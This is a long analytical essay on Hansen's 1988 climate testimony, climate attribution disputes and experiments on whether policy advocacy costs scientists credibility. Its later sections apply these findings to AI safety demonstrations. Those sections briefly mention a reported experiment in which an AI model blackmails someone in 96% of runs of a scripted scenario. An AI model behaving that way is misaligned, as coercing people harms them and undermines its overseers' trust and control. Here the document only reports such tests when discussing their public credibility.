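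Wirth's aide David Harwood recalls in Grist's *A climate hero* that they agreed to work out "when it'd be really hot", so the organisers' preference for hot weather is well supported. The story about the open windows rests on the account of one man, who later retracted it. The hot day and two banks of television lights would explain the sweating even if the windows had been closed.

The staging did not change the temperature records Hansen presented, but it probably helped him reach people. Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, cites polls in which 38% of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1981 and 79% in 1989. The drought and forest fires of summer 1988 would have raised the second figure somewhat even without a hearing.

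### What the 99% referred to

In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) separated three claims. The first, detection, was that the warming was a real trend, which he concluded "with 99 percent confidence." The world had warmed by about 0.4°C relative to the 1950–1980 average, and he put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1%.

Second, he claimed with "a high degree of confidence", but without giving a percentage, that greenhouse gases were causing the warming. The warming was about as large as his model predicted from those gases, and the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, as expected if they were responsible. He said the signal in the detailed patterns was "at best just beginning to emerge". Third, he forecast that by the 1990s, 55% to 70% of Washington's summers would be as hot as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and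 1980. He added that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

Reporters took Hansen's 99% confidence that the warming was a real trend and applied it to his claim about the cause. The Associated Press wrote that there was only a 1% chance that he was wrong about the cause, and the New York Times made the same error. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), written by sympathetic scientists, repeated it 30 years later. It is an error because a real trend can have a natural cause. Also, a 1% chance of seeing such warming by accident does not mean a 1% chance that the warming was an accident, because the second figure also depends on how plausible the alternative to chance is.

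The Associated Press correctly reported that Hansen had not blamed the drought on warming. By Hansen's account, most other outlets said that he had. Three days later, he went on television with a pair of coloured dice to explain that warming changes the odds of a hot summer without causing any particular one.

Hansen was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. He had told the senators that his model tended to produce extra heat in the Southeast and Midwest, where the drought was, and had suggested that a slow-warming Atlantic might be steering hot air there. Hansen now calls this a mistake, because the model did not simulate changes in ocean circulation. Jerome Namias, the country's most respected weather forecaster, was furious about it. A colleague asked Hansen for a written clarification to read at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences, but he refused. He thought Namias was wrong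 to deny any connection between warming and the drought, and he feared that attention to "even a minor flaw" would cast doubt on his testimony and undo any good it had done.

This refusal is better evidence than anything about the windows that a policy motive affected his conduct as a scientist. The motive made him less willing to correct a weak point in public, though it did not alter his data.

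### Hansen against his colleagues

In 1989 the journal *Science* published a news article by Richard Kerr headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". O'Donnell, citing the article, writes that Hansen's high-profile statement annoyed many of his colleagues, including some who privately agreed with it. Others thought his data did not justify his confidence.

The second group had an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Hansen measured natural variability by how far single years had strayed from a 30-year average, typically 0.13°C. A warming of 0.4°C is about three times that. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the chance of such a rise is closer to 0.1% than to the 1% he gave, so he had left some margin. But 30 years of data reveal little about natural swings that last for decades. If those swings were typically 0.2°C, the chance would be about 2%, and if they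 were 0.3°C, about 9%. In 1988 nobody could rule out such values with much confidence.

One climate scientist, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), preferred to stay anonymous because in the political arena "you lose credibility". Schneider admitted that it was hard to balance being effective with being honest, and later guidance on advocacy has tried to address this problem.

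The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, did not report a "discernible" human influence on climate until its second assessment, seven years after the hearing. In 2018 RealClimate reviewed the evidence and concluded that Hansen had been right about detection, though he could still have been more confident than the evidence allowed when he testified.

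### Words added by the White House

Hansen testified again in May 1989, before a subcommittee chaired by Senator Al Gore. As a government employee, he had to let the White House Office of Management and Budget review his statement first. Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, quotes three changes. One added a paragraph, beginning "Again, I must stress", saying that his projections should be treated as estimates from evolving models and "not as reliable predictions". Another added that the relative contribution of natural processes and human activities to the build-up of gases was scientifically unknown. The third reworded a sentence on policy to endorse only measures that made sense for reasons other than the greenhouse effect.

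Hansen objected and won one small concession, which exempted CFCs, a group of industrial gases, from the claim of ignorance. He then faxed Gore's office to suggest that the senator ask him about the first insertion. Gore arranged an interview with the New York Times, which put the story on its front page on the morning of the hearing. Gore asked why the testimony contradicted itself and added, "I think I know the answer."

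The exposure of the edits was as carefully arranged as the 1988 hearing, and Gore used it to attack President Bush, but the edits were real. Some of the added caution was defensible. In *Climate Surprises*, Hansen (1989) tells Gore that the sentence on natural processes was scientifically correct, though he would not have included it, and that models cannot make accurate local predictions. The budget office's offence was to write a first-person judgement for Hansen that he rejected. Officials with a policy motive changed the wording of a finding before its audience heard it.

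When Gore, his ally, spoke of scientists telling "the truth", Hansen interrupted to say that truth and opinion were different things. Another witness, Jerry Mahlman, had put the chance of more extensive mid-continental droughts at two in three. Hansen thought the chance was much higher, but said this was his opinion, not a consensus.

### Checking the forecast

In 1988, Hansen showed the senators model runs for three scenarios. In scenario A, which he called "business as usual", greenhouse gases kept growing at an accelerating rate. In scenario C, drastic cuts stopped their growth by 2000. Scenario B lay in between, and the scientific paper behind the testimony called it "more plausible".

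The climatologist Patrick Michaels had been criticising Hansen since January 1989, when he wrote, wrongly according to Columbia Climate School's *James Hansen’s Climate Warning, 30 Years Later* (2018), that 1988 had not been the warmest year on record. In June 1998 Michaels wrote in a newspaper column that Hansen's model had predicted 0.34°C of warming between 1988 and 1997. A month later he told a House committee that it had predicted 0.45°C, more than four times the warming that had occurred. Hansen complained that Michaels had erased the curves for scenarios B and C from the chart and shown only A.

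Readers could see the problem with Michaels's chart without knowing about his long relationship with a coal industry association. *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988*, published on Climate Audit, a site generally critical of mainstream climate science, agrees that he should have shown all three curves. His defence, reported in Skeptical Science's *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 2*, was that emissions had followed business as usual. He could have argued that openly, with the other scenarios still on the chart.

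Nine years was also too short for a good test. Yearly fluctuations of 0.13°C typically throw off the difference between two single years by about 0.18°C. Even if the underlying climate had warmed by 0.25°C over the nine years, comparing the first year with the last would have shown 0.11°C or less more than a fifth of the time.

Three decades of observations allow a much better test. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 forecasts published between 1970 and 2007. Hansen's Scenario B had nearly 0.3°C of warming a decade, about 50% more than the roughly 0.2°C that occurred. Anyone who had taken Scenario B as a plain prediction would have badly overestimated the pace of warming.

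A climate forecast combines a guess about what people will emit with a calculation of how the planet will respond. To test only the calculation, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming with the forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences impose on the planet. In 1989 Hansen had illustrated forcing with a Christmas-tree bulb of about one watt shining on every square metre of the Earth. Hansen's model was consistent with observations on this measure. Of the 17 forecasts, 10 matched the observed temperatures directly, and 14 matched after adjusting for forcing.

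Climate Etc.'s *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018) objects to corrections of this kind. It argues that converting gas concentrations into forcing is an essential part of the modelling, and that Hansen's carbon dioxide forecast was close to what happened, so there was little to excuse. The objection would hold if the model had miscalculated the heating from a given amount of gas, but the excess came mainly from methane and CFCs, which grew much less than scenario B assumed. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group whose scientist Michael Oppenheimer testified beside Hansen in 1988, points to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty phasing out CFCs that a climate model could not be expected to predict.

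The model was still somewhat too sensitive. It projected eventual warming of 4.2°C if carbon dioxide doubled. RealClimate estimates that about 3.6°C would have matched the observed trend better, and Skeptical Science suggests 3.4°C. Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen as head of the institute, was involved in both the 2020 study and the RealClimate post. But Hausfather and colleagues published their data and code, so a sceptic can repeat the comparison.

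### The later activist

Hansen spent most of the 1990s away from the press. His debate with Michaels in November 1998 was only his second public debate. His open activism came later. Police arrested him at a protest against coal mining in 2009 and at one against an oil pipeline in 2011, and he left NASA in 2013 to campaign full-time.

None of this could affect a forecast published in a journal in 1988. It is harder to say whether activism damaged the forecast's reputation. Michaels made his main attacks before any of the arrests, so the arrests cannot explain the attacks. A critic who already doubted the model could later cite the arrests as confirmation, but the technical dispute in 2018 was still about forcing and trends. Randomised studies of climate scientists' credibility can separate the effect of advocacy from prior doubts better than Hansen's case can.

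Activism gives a better reason to look closely at Hansen's newer claims, where he had choices to make after he had become a campaigner.

### Putting odds on a single disaster

Hansen had told the senators that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect. Later researchers found that they could instead estimate how much warming had changed the chance of such a drought. The physicist Myles Allen raised the idea in *Nature* in 2003, in an essay about who might be liable for climate damage. World Weather Attribution, a group co-founded by the climatologist Friederike Otto, now publishes these estimates within days or weeks, while a disaster is still in the news. The group expects journalists, governments and courts to use them, and Otto has said that researchers first proposed such studies with the courts in mind.

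The researchers first define the event, for example as the average temperature over a certain region and number of days. They use weather records to estimate how often such an event occurs now and how often it would have occurred in a cooler world without human warming. They then repeat the comparison in several climate models, leaving out any that simulate the region's weather badly, and combine the results. The probability ratio is the chance of the event today divided by its chance in the cooler world.

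In the spring of 2022, an early heatwave struck India and Pakistan. World Weather Attribution estimated that such heat now had about a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and that warming had made it about 30 times more likely. By these estimates, such heat would occur about once in 3,000 years without warming. No weather record is nearly that long, so the ratio depends heavily on the models and on the curve that researchers fit to the data.

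The ratio also depends on how the event is defined. For the same season, Britain's Met Office estimated how often the average temperature for April and May would break the record set in 2010. It found that warming had raised the chance from once in 312 years to about once in three years, a ratio of 100. The two results do not conflict, but campaigners and sceptics could each quote the one that suits them.

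The group published its procedure in a journal as *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip et al., 2020). It covers which disasters qualify for study and how to define them, test models and report results. A published protocol makes it harder to change the method after a disappointing result, and using several models lets readers see when one model's result differs from the others. After a disaster, researchers must still choose which region and how many days to analyze, so they keep some discretion.

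### When the answer is "little or none"

Southern Madagascar got about 60% of its usual rain over two rainy seasons between 2019 and 2021. The UN's World Food Programme warned of a famine caused by climate change. In December 2021, World Weather Attribution reported that a drought this severe had about a 1 in 135 chance of happening in any year, and that warming had not significantly raised that chance. Any effect was too small to distinguish from natural variability. The group blamed the food crisis largely on poverty, reliance on rain-fed crops and disruption from the pandemic.

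This result was inconvenient for people who wanted to use the famine as evidence of the harm emissions do, and the group published it while the World Food Programme's account was still current. In 2023 the group also found little sign of climate change in the heavy spring rain that flooded Emilia-Romagna in Italy. Such releases are good evidence that it does not simply hide unwelcome answers, but confirming that it publishes every study it begins would require a public list of the studies it started.

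Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who calls this work "weather attribution alchemy", argues that its legal and political purpose affects which events the group studies and how it presents them. He also objects to the group issuing press releases before peer review. The group replies that its methods have been peer-reviewed, that many of the studies later appear in journals, and that it selects disasters by their human toll, using thresholds such as 100 deaths. The Madagascar study appeared in a journal in 2022 with the same conclusion. But far more disasters meet the thresholds than the group has time to study, so someone still has to choose among them.

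Even a group with no motive to favor one finding would get lopsided results if it studied only disasters that happened. If heatwaves and cold spells each used to cause ten disasters a century, and warming made heatwaves ten times as common and cold spells ten times as rare, the next century would have 100 heatwave disasters and one cold-spell disaster. Researchers who studied them all would write 100 reports finding that warming had raised the odds and one finding that it had lowered them. Each report could be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from the count that 99% of dangerous weather had become more likely, because the cold spells that warming prevented would not be studied.

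Pielke's concern about selection is therefore a good reason to distrust a tally of the group's findings, but a much weaker reason to distrust a single probability ratio, which a critic can test by changing the region, the dates or the models.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, some of whom also work with World Weather Attribution, estimated that ten days of heat had killed about 2,300 people in 12 European cities, and that about 1,500 of them would have survived without climate change. They calculated these deaths from earlier data on heat and mortality because actual counts were not yet available. A headline about 1,500 deaths can easily lead readers to think that someone counted them. The estimate also carries the uncertainty of both a weather model and a mortality model, so it needed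 more caution than a probability ratio.

Later that month the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers, including Judith Curry, who runs the blog Climate Etc. They questioned attribution studies, using the 2021 heatwave in western North America as an example. World Weather Attribution had called that heat virtually impossible without climate change, while the reviewers stressed the unusual weather pattern behind it. Both can be right, because a small amount of warming can greatly change the odds of an extreme. World Weather Attribution estimated that warming added about 2°C to the heatwave, a small part of its departure from normal. But when a temperature is already near the limit of what a region can reach, two degrees can turn an almost impossible event into a very rare one.

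The review also had a policy purpose. The department released it on the day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. More than 85 climate scientists published a joint rebuttal. The timing is a good reason to check which studies the five reviewers left out. Otto's remark about courts similarly justifies checking how her group defines its events.

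In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, which educates US federal judges, removed a chapter on climate science from the new edition of its manual on scientific evidence. Republican state attorneys general had complained that the chapter was biased. Parties to climate lawsuits can still call expert witnesses on attribution, but judges now have less help from a neutral source in telling a sound probability ratio from a poor one.

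## Experiments on scientists who argue for policies

Experiments can separate the effect of advocacy from doubts readers already had, which was not possible in Hansen's case. Researchers randomly assign readers to groups, describe the same fictional scientist to every group, and include his argument for a policy in only some of the descriptions. They then compare how the groups rate him. Because the assignment is random, existing doubts should be about equally common in every group.

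*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually score a scientist's credibility. People rate the scientist on nine traits in three groups: competence (expert, competent, intelligent), integrity (trustworthy, honest, sincere) and goodwill (sensitive, concerned about society, caring towards it). Researchers usually average the nine ratings into one score, so a gain in goodwill can hide a loss of integrity.

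### Popular and unpopular policies

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the most often cited of these experiments in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. A member of the team writes in The Conversation (*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*) that participants read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. According to Eos, the six versions of the post ranged from a plain report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to calls for specific measures, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants.

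Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 Americans in the sample viewed Wilson with more suspicion only when he supported building new nuclear power plants. Even then, his credibility fell only slightly, and trust in the scientific community hardly changed. Kotcher's team thought the issue probably mattered more than advocacy itself. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

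A single loss of credibility among several comparisons could be due to chance. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) looked for the same effect on four topics. They had 2,453 American adults read an extract from a newspaper opinion article, again by Dr. Wilson. Some read only about a danger, such as the flu. Others also read a call for a mild law, such as requiring signs about hand washing, or a contentious one, such as compulsory annual flu shots.

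The table compares the two groups who read advocacy with the group who read only about the danger. Readers rated credibility on an eight-point scale. The last column shows, on a seven-point scale, how much they thought Wilson wrote to give impartial information. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The figures come from a later erratum, *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019).

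| Topic | Credibility, mild policy | Credibility, contentious policy | Impartiality, contentious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* | −0.68* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.43* |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* | −0.28 |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 | −0.17 |

The call for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. Controversy alone does not explain the drop, because readers found the contentious climate policy nearly as controversial as the flu shots (3.5 against 3.6 on a five-point scale), yet it did not lower his ratings. Beall and colleagues suggest that a vaccine mandate feels more personal because it applies to everyone's body. The climate policy restricted building on the coast, where few readers owned land. A review article summarised in Scimex's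 *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority* makes a similar distinction: scientists can call for climate action in general and stay trustworthy, but they may lose credibility if they call for a specific policy that is unpopular.

The experimenters also asked readers what they thought Wilson's motives were. Readers who thought he wanted to serve the public rated him higher, and those who thought he wanted personal gain rated him lower. Believing that he wanted to persuade people, the motive that critics of advocacy worry about most, was never associated with a lower rating, and on two topics it was associated with a higher one. But the researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, and readers may credit a scientist with good motives because they already like him.

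In a survey by Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2020), *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, 74% of the American public and 70% of the German public thought climate scientists should actively advocate for specific climate policies. Respondents thought a hypothetical scientist who did so was no less honest or trustworthy and was more likely to be acting in society's interest, but was less objective.

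None of the nine questions in the usual credibility scale is about objectivity, which is a serious gap for anyone applying the results to safety demonstrations. Like the listeners in Wood's account, a reader can believe that a researcher is sincere and still doubt her finding. That reader would discount her demonstration, but the scale would show no loss of credibility. The last column of the table supports this concern. On severe weather, Wilson's overall credibility rose while his perceived impartiality seems to have fallen, though that fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

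### Garden tiles in the Netherlands

Van Sebille and colleagues chose a less contentious subject, the paving in private gardens. They took an answer from KlimaatHelpdesk, a Dutch website where scientists reply to questions from the public, and attributed it to a fictional professor of ecology and climate. In the neutral version, the professor explained in 331 words that plants cool a city and reduce flooding. The advocacy version added about 90 words, in which he told everyone to "get rid of those garden tiles" and said the government should do more to encourage green gardens. Each version came with either a bar chart or a photograph.

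In January 2025, 996 Dutch adults each saw one of the four combinations of text and picture. All four groups rated the professor highly, averaging between 5.1 and 5.3 out of seven, and no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers compared the two texts regardless of picture, participants rated the advocate higher (p = 0.005). A gap at least that large would occur in about one experiment in 200 if the texts made no difference.

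Ignoring the pictures is reasonable, because the team had registered its question about the two texts in advance. But it had predicted no difference, and the one it found is small, about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale, judging by the p-value and the group sizes. The clearest gain was in how sensitive the professor seemed.

It is also unclear whether advocacy caused the gain. The advocate mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden and dug a basin to collect rainwater, and readers found his text much more personal. Readers may have liked him for following his own advice. He was also not a very forceful advocate, since fewer than 40% of his readers agreed that the text reflected his personal views.

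Advocacy also had a small polarising effect (p = 0.029). Readers worried about climate change found the advocate more credible than the neutral professor, while the least worried readers found him less credible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advocacy raises a scientist's rating by 0.3 points among the 70% of people who share his concern and lowers it by 0.2 points among the other 30%. His average rating rises by 0.15 points, about as much as in the Dutch experiment, even though the people he most needs to convince trust him less.

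Readers of the advocate's text felt no greater urge to green their gardens than readers of the neutral text, apart from a small difference among people whose gardens were already mostly green and who had little left to do. Among owners of mostly tiled gardens, the neutral text seemed to work slightly better, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Van Sebille declared that he is an ambassador for KlimaatHelpdesk, and his team hopes the results will encourage willing scientists to speak out. A sceptic could therefore suspect the researchers of choosing an easy topic. They acknowledge that garden tiles are an uncontroversial subject and that a more controversial one might have given a different result. They also published their data.

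### Parties and candidates

Scientists lose much more credibility when they reveal which party they support. In *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), a working paper from the University of Warwick, 1,700 Americans rated invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. A second sample of 2,000 confirmed the main results. Participants found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. Moderate posts lowered credibility by 9% for Republicans and 7% for Democrats. Participants were also less willing to read what the partisan scientists wrote.

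The penalty depended on the reader's party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred a moderately Republican scientist. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists from several countries, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. Their penalties for Democratic scientists were too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal.

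In a further test, the researchers separated party signals from the subject of the research. They found that an economist could lose credibility with some readers just by posting about politically charged research that did not fit those readers' views. A scientist who made no policy demands could still lose credibility this way. So when people reject a finding on a charged subject, the advocacy attached to it may not be the reason.

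These results don't necessarily contradict Kotcher's, because the treatments were different. Wilson supported a climate measure, while the academics in the later experiment showed which political side they were on. The later experiment's format may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants compared short profiles in which politics was the most striking feature. The team also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the one it had measured.

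The journal *Nature* went further than any of these academics when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half of them saw a summary of the endorsement, and the other half saw a notice about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. The first loss is about three times the size of the one Wilson suffered over flu shots.

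The loss of trust also affected behaviour. When Zhang offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for those from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' requests hardly changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

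Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who were sure that it had. This suggests that they learned something new about the journal from the message and were not just reminded of a political quarrel. If so, an organisation whose politics are already well known may lose less trust when it repeats them.

The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that trust in other scientists fell.

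### Protests and carbon footprints

The evidence is mixed on scientists who go beyond recommending a policy and march or break the law for a cause. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which each participant read profiles of two environmental scientists. In the first, with 491 Americans, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public talks and interviews, but was no less persuasive. In the second, with 636 participants, one of the scientists had helped block trains carrying plastic goods or gas and been arrested. Participants thought he was less competent than a colleague who stuck to research and teaching, and they trusted his field less.

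The loss in the first experiment may have come more from what the scientists said about themselves than from the rallies. The activist wrote that he saw no strong divide between his research and his activism, while the other scientist promised to convey his findings "as a neutral expert". Readers also saw the two profiles one after the other, which invites a direct comparison that people seldom make in ordinary life.

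Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found, more reassuringly, that trust in environmental scientists as a group did not suffer when one of them joined or endorsed a protest. They had 2,856 Americans read a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist joined the protest in some versions, only endorsed it in others, and did not appear in the rest. The data were 38 times as likely if the scientist's involvement made no difference to trust in the group as if it did.

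The evidence on the individual scientist was much weaker, with a ratio of 1.85. A reader who had thought "no difference" 50% likely should raise that to about 65%. Thürmer and colleagues also note that no version included a scientist who stayed out of the protest. The experiment compared joining a protest with endorsing one, so it could not show whether both had reduced his credibility. His involvement did not change support for drilling, so it did not help the cause either.

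Researchers surveyed Americans just before and after the March for Science in 2017 and found that liberals' attitudes towards scientists had become more positive and conservatives' more negative. The conservatives' shift was in the same direction as the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement on Trump supporters, although the marchers had not endorsed a candidate.

Scientists can also lose credibility through their private conduct. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues reported in 2016 that people found a climate researcher much less credible if they learned that his own carbon footprint was large. Van Sebille and colleagues recount that learning this also weakened people's intentions to change their own energy use, and that a second study in 2019 found less support for the policies the researcher recommended. A researcher's flights don't affect whether insulation saves energy, but they may be evidence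 of how seriously he takes his own warnings. The Dutch professor who had dug up his own tiles may have gained credibility because his conduct matched his advice.

### Openness about aims and values

If hidden motives arouse suspicion, stating them openly might help. In 2012, Anna Rabinovich and colleagues tested a related idea by leading some participants to believe that most climate scientists aim to inform the public, and others to believe that most aim to persuade it. Participants then read either an informative or a persuasive message. According to Beall and colleagues, each message earned more trust when it matched what readers expected, and even the informative message lowered trust among people who expected persuasion.

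Van Sebille and colleagues conclude from this that a scientist who is open about his motives avoids the loss of trust. This goes slightly beyond the experiment, which changed what readers believed about climate scientists in general. A scientist's own declaration might work differently, since readers might dislike the motives he declares. The second half of the result is also a problem for safety researchers, because an audience that already thinks of them as campaigners may find a dry technical report evasive.

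Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, directly tested the effect of a scientist declaring personal values. They showed 494 Americans a slide by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, about whether bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, harms people. Spence concluded either that it did or that it did not. On some slides he also declared that his top priority was either economic growth or public health.

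Compared with saying nothing about his values, saying he valued growth lowered Spence's rating by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, and saying he valued public health lowered it by 0.31. The losses were mostly larger when his conclusion was the one readers would expect from his values. When he valued growth and found the chemical harmless, he lost 1.16 points among readers who put public health first, and 0.82 even among those who shared his preference for growth. When he valued public health and still found the chemical harmless, neither group rated him significantly lower. This fits the older finding that people are more likely to believe a speaker who takes an unexpected position. But splitting 494 people into so many groups left few in each, and Elliott and colleagues described the results as exploratory.

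The penalty for openness may not exist. Hicks and Lobato repeated the experiment in *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022) and found no evidence of the penalty, or that readers favour scientists who share their values. They did find evidence that the scientist's conclusion mattered. In the original experiment, Spence gained 1.05 points by concluding that the chemical was harmful, more than he lost on average by declaring either set of values. People who warn of a danger may therefore start with an advantage over those who deny it, at least when the subject is a chemical in food packaging.

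### From professors to AI companies

None of these experiments varied the messenger or the motive behind a claim about AI risk. The closest is *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, in which American adults read a medical scientist's account of why he was developing AI to diagnose disease. Readers who thought he was benevolent were more absorbed in his story and identified with him more. But he was promising a benefit rather than warning of a risk, and the result is only a correlation between readers' impression of his benevolence and their other reactions to the story.

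People probably do not judge an AI company as they judge a professor, so the other results may not apply to companies. Earlier research by Christine Critchley, which Beall and colleagues cite, found that the public trusted university scientists more than privately funded ones, whom it suspected of seeking personal gain. In Beall's own experiment, that suspicion was the one associated with lower credibility on all four topics. A company that warns about AI while selling it also resembles Attari's researcher with the large carbon footprint. People may doubt the warning because the company keeps selling AI, or believe it and wonder why the company doesn't stop.

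The experiments also included no opponents to accuse Dr. Wilson of working for a vaccine manufacturer, but many people heard about Anthropic's demonstrations together with an accusation of regulatory capture. Once someone points out a motive, readers who would otherwise have ignored it may care about it a good deal. The small effects in these experiments are therefore better evidence of what advocacy does by itself than of what it does when opponents respond publicly.

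People who trust a messenger less do not always believe the message less. Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement trusted the journal much less, but they were not significantly less likely to believe in human-caused climate change. The 95% confidence interval rules out a drop in belief of more than about 0.14 standard deviations.

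That is mildly encouraging for safety researchers, but most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before 2021, so one more quotation could hardly have moved them. Far fewer people have a settled opinion on whether an AI model would blackmail someone. They are also less able to check this for themselves, and may depend more on what they think of the source. Wilson's readers also had little reason to doubt that flu is dangerous, while anyone who hears about a blackmail experiment has to trust the researchers' account of how they arrived at the scenario.

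The last gap is that these experiments tested the public, while many demonstrations are meant for legislators. Legislators have staff who can read the full report, and they hear from lobbyists on the other side, so a single impression of the researchers may matter less to them. But they also belong to parties, and party differences produced the largest losses in these experiments. Researchers cannot fully control whether people see them as partisan, as the officials' "radical Democrat" remark about Anthropic's outside assessor showed. If a bill needs votes from both parties, a demonstration that pleases one side and alienates the other can lose necessary votes even if the scientists' average rating rises.

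## Practices meant to keep demonstrations trusted

Researchers who want support from both parties could publish their findings and leave recommendations to other people. Some scientists think all researchers should work this way. Others think it is irresponsible to describe a danger without saying what to do about it, and some accept advocacy as long as the advocates declare it.

### Whether researchers should recommend policies

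Roger Pielke Jr., the critic of weather attribution, described four roles for scientists in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes results without considering how anyone will use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, and an honest broker lays out the options and their likely consequences. After the blackmail experiment, a pure scientist would have reported only the blackmail rates. An arbiter would have told a senator, if asked, whether models already on sale behaved this way. An advocate might have called for a licensing law, and an honest broker would have compared licensing with liability rules, mandatory incident reports and doing nothing.

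Pielke considers all four roles legitimate. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as though the science required it. The best argument for separation is that no experimental result requires a particular policy. Two legislators can agree that a model blackmails someone in 96% of runs of a scripted scenario and still disagree about licensing, because one worries more about rare disasters and the other about small firms. Knowing a lot about AI models does not make a researcher better at weighing those concerns.

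In a 2024 commentary, the geographer Ulf Büntgen argued on different grounds for separating climate science from activism. He worried that scientists who become activists have an interest in how their studies turn out. But a researcher who fears a danger has that interest whether or not she campaigns, so staying silent may only hide it. Christel van Eck, Lydia Messling and Katharine Hayhoe made a related point in reply, calling the neutrality of science a myth. Büntgen could still answer that campaigning makes the problem worse, since publishing a result that contradicts one's own speeches is embarrassing.

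Michael Nelson and John Vucetich reviewed the arguments about advocacy by environmental scientists in 2009 and concluded that scientists are citizens first and have a duty to advocate, provided they do so transparently and with good reasons. This duty does not specify where they should advocate, so a researcher could make her proposals in a newspaper and keep them out of the paper that reports the experiment.

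Campaigners on AI add that legislators hear mostly from industry if researchers say nothing. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the think tank CeSIA estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This is a guess, but he also cites a count showing that 84 of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 were with civil society. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation and found the word "takeover" in only one, though a word search misses organisations that describe the same risk differently. He asks readers to "discount accordingly" because his think tank does the kind of work he recommends.

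There is some evidence that briefings can win support. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, leticiagarcia (2025) describes meeting British parliamentarians on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for licensing advanced AI. She found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One in three publicly backed the group's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk. Those who agreed to meet may have been unusually receptive, and there was no comparison group, so the briefings may have won less of this support than the figure suggests.

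leticiagarcia did not rely on her own authority. She thought that a policy adviser could not make the case for extinction risk convincingly, so she quoted a 2023 statement by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs. Campaigners therefore have something to lose if legislators come to see the scientists as campaigners too. On the other hand, the scientists who signed that statement had also taken a public position, and without it she would have had less to quote.

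Scientists can disclose their values as a compromise between silence and open campaigning. Gavin Schmidt, Hansen's successor at NASA, has argued that scientists who advocate should state the values behind their recommendations and keep them distinct from the research. Readers can then decide how much to discount what the scientist says. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether declaring values reduces trust in a scientist.

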